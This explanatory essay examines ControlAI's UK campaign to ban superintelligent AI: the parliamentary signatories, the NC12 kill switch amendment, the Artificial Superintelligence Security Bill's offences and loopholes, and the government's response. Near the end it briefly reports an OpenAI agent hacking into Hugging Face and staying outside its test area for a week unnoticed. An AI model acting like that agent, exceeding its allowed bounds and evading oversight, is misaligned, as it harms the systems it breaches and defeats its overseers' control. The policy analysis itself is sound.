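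Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister, complained in the same article that governments were far behind the AI companies and were letting them proceed with almost no regulation, even as senior figures in the field warned of the dangers. His complaint is close to ControlAI's argument, though he didn't specify what the rules should be. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, had more concerns, including AI's effects on mental health and the environment. He wanted a watchdog for the public sector's use of AI and minimum testing standards for new models. ControlAI's campaign barely addresses most of this, but its statement is general enough for him to support.

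ControlAI's home page features Camrose, Lord Clement-Jones, Dodds and Whittingdale without giving their reasons. The best guide to why the last three signed is what they have done elsewhere. Clement-Jones chaired a Lords committee on AI that concluded in 2018 that blanket AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate at that stage. He has since introduced his own bill on public bodies' use of algorithms, a much more immediate subject than extinction. Dodds had no ministerial responsibility for technology, and her resignation over cuts to foreign aid does not explain her signature.

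Whittingdale is a former culture secretary who, as a minister in 2023, took a bill through the Commons to ease businesses' data protection duties. His signature is notable because he does not generally favour regulating technology. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and film director, is much keener on it. She founded 5Rights, a charity that campaigns for children's online safety, and in 2025 she led the Lords' attempts to make AI companies disclose the copyright works they train on. She had been fighting the technology industry for years before ControlAI asked for her support.

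## What has the list been used for in Parliament, and with what result?

When the list passed 100 names in December 2025, the press coverage attributed views to its signatories that aren't in the campaign statement. City AM described them as a cross-party group arguing that superintelligence could become "the most perilous technological development since nuclear weapons" and urging Keir Starmer, then prime minister, to resist American pressure against strict rules. The statement mentions neither nuclear weapons nor the United States. Friedman initially reported in The Epoch Times that Hinton and Bengio backed ControlAI's campaign. The paper issued a correction because they had signed only the 2023 extinction statement.

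The technology department told Friedman that "AI is already regulated in the UK" under a range of existing rules. It had sounded less dismissive on 3 December, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". The answer appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary records. Ministers therefore already accepted that the danger might be real, but disagreed with the campaign about whether it required a new law.

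Alex Sobel used the list more carefully that month in the LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). He quoted the statement's third paragraph and cited the coalition of more than 100 parliamentarians as evidence that he was "not alone". He wanted a bill aimed at the most powerful systems, with the AI Security Institute as regulator and specialised AI left free to develop, but nine months later he was asking for a ban.

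### Debates in the Lords

Peers raised superintelligence with ministers at least twice in early 2026, first in a debate and then in an oral question. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a signatory, secured the debate on 8 January (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such debates can't change the law, but a minister has to answer. The speech making the case for action urged the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. None of these demands is in the campaign statement, so the debate was already about ControlAI's full programme eight months before the superintelligence ban bill.

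On 3 February, Baroness Berger asked the government when it expected superintelligence and how it would affect Britain. Lord Leong replied for the government that there was "considerable debate", according to Parallel Parliament. He said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, which would significantly affect the economy and national security. He also pointed to the AI Security Institute's work on serious risks.

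Another peer, who had co-founded a business AI group, was more sceptical. According to Westminster Brief, the peer said most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", and asked what ministers were doing to help small British AI firms win government contracts. Leong's answer was more worrying. The next general election is due by August 2029, so if the experts he mentioned are right, the current Parliament may be the last with time to legislate before artificial general intelligence arrives.

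### The kill switch amendment

In March 2026 Sobel proposed new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Amending a government bill is often a better route than introducing a separate one, because the government has already set aside time to pass it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes NC12 as a last-resort power for a minister to order data centres in Britain to shut down during an AI emergency. NC12 would also have put a definition of superintelligence into law, which ControlAI thought might be a world first.

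More than ten MPs from several parties backed the amendment. Even if all of them were on the list, about three-quarters of the 44 MPs named there did not back it, though doing so would have taken little more effort than the one email needed to sign the campaign statement.

NC12 was not added to the bill in the Commons. In a July PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel encouraged the Lords to take it forward in the autumn. Peers were still examining the bill in detail in the week of 7 September, according to the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2026). The government added inspection and testing powers in October, but these fall well short of a power to switch off a data centre.

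The kill switch would have had limited use against superintelligence because it covered only data centres in Britain, while most of the computing power behind the leading models is in the United States. Sobel conceded that the power had limits and that the "deeper problem" was what to do about systems more capable than the engineers and security services overseeing them. He proposed stopping anyone from building such systems.

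### The superintelligence ban bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher up to ten minutes to argue for a new law. One opponent can speak for just as long before the House decides whether to let the bill proceed. MPs often agree without a vote, since agreeing doesn't commit them to supporting the bill later. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes Sobel's warning that a superintelligent system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

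ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not refer to how intelligent the system is. The bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate such a system.

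Much of the bill deals with three kinds of precursor, because a ban that took effect only once a system could defeat the army would come too late.

| Precursor | What the bill names | What the bill would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power from AI chips | Make designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what |
| Skills | Independently hacking systems, manipulating people into harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology | Require precautions against improving these skills, and make deliberate improvement a crime |
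| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Make it a crime |

An individual who broke the main prohibitions could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have to order the models involved to be destroyed. Prosecutors could prove recklessness instead of intent. A developer whose work had materially improved one of the listed skills would be presumed to have created a substantial risk. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence.

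The skills provisions could cover much ordinary work. A British security firm that trained an AI agent to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, would be improving the same skill a criminal needs, and its staff could face life sentences. The bill also requires ministers to restrict abilities that carry over into the listed skills. General programming ability, one of the main things people use AI for, is an obvious candidate.

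By contrast, the bill may be too weak on automated research. Its section on the subject applies only where AI decides or materially influences the direction of the work and no human has specified or approved the plans before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore let AI design and run nearly all its experiments, as long as a researcher approved the plans before each stage. The section on skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the section on automated research has no such rule, which is a serious gap in a bill meant to stop AI from building its own successors.

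Work done wholly abroad would not be an offence. But staff at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could be liable for work on a model trained in an American data centre if they did a substantial part of it in Britain. The bill relies on a treaty to cover everyone else. The home secretary would have to seek a worldwide prohibition, hold ministerial meetings on it at least twice a year and report to Parliament annually.

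ControlAI says on its campaign page that "top Parliamentary lawyers" helped with a draft that it presented to No. 10. The published bill still has some small drafting errors. For example, the penalty for failing to take precautions refers to the wrong subsection. A committee could easily correct these errors, but the bill was unlikely to reach one.

Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, was listed for Friday 13 November. Ten Minute Rule bills usually come low on a Friday's list, and once time runs out a single MP can block one by objecting, so this one very probably wasn't debated that day. It had not become law by early December, and ministers were still refusing to legislate on frontier AI.

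### The September letter

On 11 September, three days after Sobel introduced the bill, ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support it. They also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, and to build "a coalition of the willing". Stan reports that 15 former ministers signed. So did former head of the civil service Robin Butler, former first minister of Northern Ireland Arlene Foster, and broadcaster Floella Benjamin.

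The letter is the best evidence of how many legislators support a prohibition. About one in 20 members of the two Houses signed it. At least three of them, Butler, John McDonnell and Zac Goldsmith, had already supported the campaign statement, but the press named too few of the others to show how many were new supporters.

In May, lgonza counted 93 signatories at Westminster. At most, about three-quarters of them, or slightly more, went on to back a ban by signing the letter. The share would be that high only if everyone who signed the letter was among those 93. The 32 devolved signatories are left out because the letter came from MPs and peers.

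Parliamentarians who did not sign may have opposed a ban or missed the email. Some who signed may have wanted a treaty but not read the clauses on life imprisonment. Signatories were also unlikely to have to live with the bill's consequences, because ministers had already rejected it.

### The government's position

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that on the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government called it the wrong approach but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. The October clause on inspecting and testing AI systems fits that description. The main legislation ministers had promised until then was instead meant to help Britain seize the opportunities of AI. A minister had told the Lords about this "regulation for growth Bill" in July, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

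Burnham's language changed sharply on 30 November, when he told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI companies might be approaching the point where AI could improve itself with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes him calling this "a dangerous tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would use the G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

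The compact would have four guardrails. Humans must be able to see when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The recent Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services.

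Burnham was now warning about automated AI research, which the ban bill lists as an accelerant. Sobel wanted to make it a crime, but Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with testing. Less than a week later Reynolds, his business secretary, ruled out making independent testing a legal duty. The third guardrail would therefore depend on the companies' cooperation, at least in Britain.

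### Objections to a ban

ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed one in the United States. His bill has drawn some of the sharpest published criticism. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that the bill would ban traits that its sponsors say today's AI already has.

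The objection is only partly right about the British bill. No current system can render the armed forces ineffective, but current systems can hack, as OpenAI's agents showed in July by breaking into Hugging Face. Sobel's bill would make it a crime to train a successor to hack better, even if the successor was nowhere near superintelligent. ControlAI could reply that this is deliberate, because developers can't know in advance which improvement will make a model uncontrollable. That is a reasonable argument for covering today's AI, but a bill that does so is much broader than a ban on a hypothetical future technology.

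Others, including Reynolds, object that Britain can't solve the problem alone. In July, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, that Burnham's challenge would be to balance domestic priorities against "a sharpening geopolitical environment". Lord Browne replies to the objection in his commentary for RUSI that a British ban would be only the first step. He adds that the AI Security Institute can't protect Britain from a superintelligent system built elsewhere.

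A domestic ban can't do that either, as Browne accepts. Its value depends on whether it would persuade other countries to follow. Sobel admitted in July that his bill might not deliver an international agreement by itself, but hoped it would at least "compel the government to reckon with the threats". The UK would have little to bargain with, because it would be giving up something it was unlikely to build. It might still have some influence as an example, especially while chairing the G20.

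The bill also gives the home secretary a great deal of discretion to set, by regulation, the precautions developers must take. Parliament could reject these regulations but would not have to approve them. Ignoring them would be an offence and could also be used as evidence of recklessness, which carries the heavier penalties. The home secretary would have to publish the reasoning behind the rules and review it every six months. That offers some protection, but MPs would normally want a say in rules that could contribute to a life sentence.

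### How much was ControlAI's doing?

ControlAI drafted the ban bill and worked with Sobel on NC12, so it can fairly claim credit for both. It is much less clear that the group caused the January debate. It may have prompted the debate, but it did not create the concern behind it. Fairfax had supported the group's earlier deepfakes campaign, and a speaker in the debate described a lifelong interest in the subject that began with a book called *The Silicon Idol*. He recalled speaking about the subject in the Lords in his twenties.

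Other parliamentarians were working on AI independently of ControlAI. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a general AI regulation bill in 2023, before ControlAI began its outreach on superintelligence. On 4 June 2026 he led a debate on the case for a cross-sector AI law (reproduced on Parallel Parliament). The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, held an inquiry into AI regulation and published written evidence in April.

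Events also helped the campaign. Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenAI agent had been outside its test area for a week before the company noticed, and that someone had already reported the break-in to the FBI by then. In November a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

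Burnham gave that figure to the Liaison Committee. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he said that the AI Security Institute, other leaders and the AI companies had changed his mind, and that some people at the companies had told him intervention was needed. The institute had written to him the day before, warning that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, pointed out that the four guardrails echoed many of the principles in his own committee's report on AI safety.

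Burnham's account doesn't mention ControlAI, but that doesn't prove much, because politicians seldom credit a pressure group for a change of policy. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, but Burnham didn't take over until July. Its strongest claim to have influenced him concerns Britain's G20 presidency. Sobel called in July for Britain to put AI safety on the presidency's agenda, the letter repeated the request on 11 September, and Burnham promised that same month to put AI at the top of the agenda. But he had other reasons to do so, including the companies' warnings and the fact that Britain hosted the first AI safety summit. His four guardrails also leave out the central demand of Sobel's bill, a prohibition on superintelligence.
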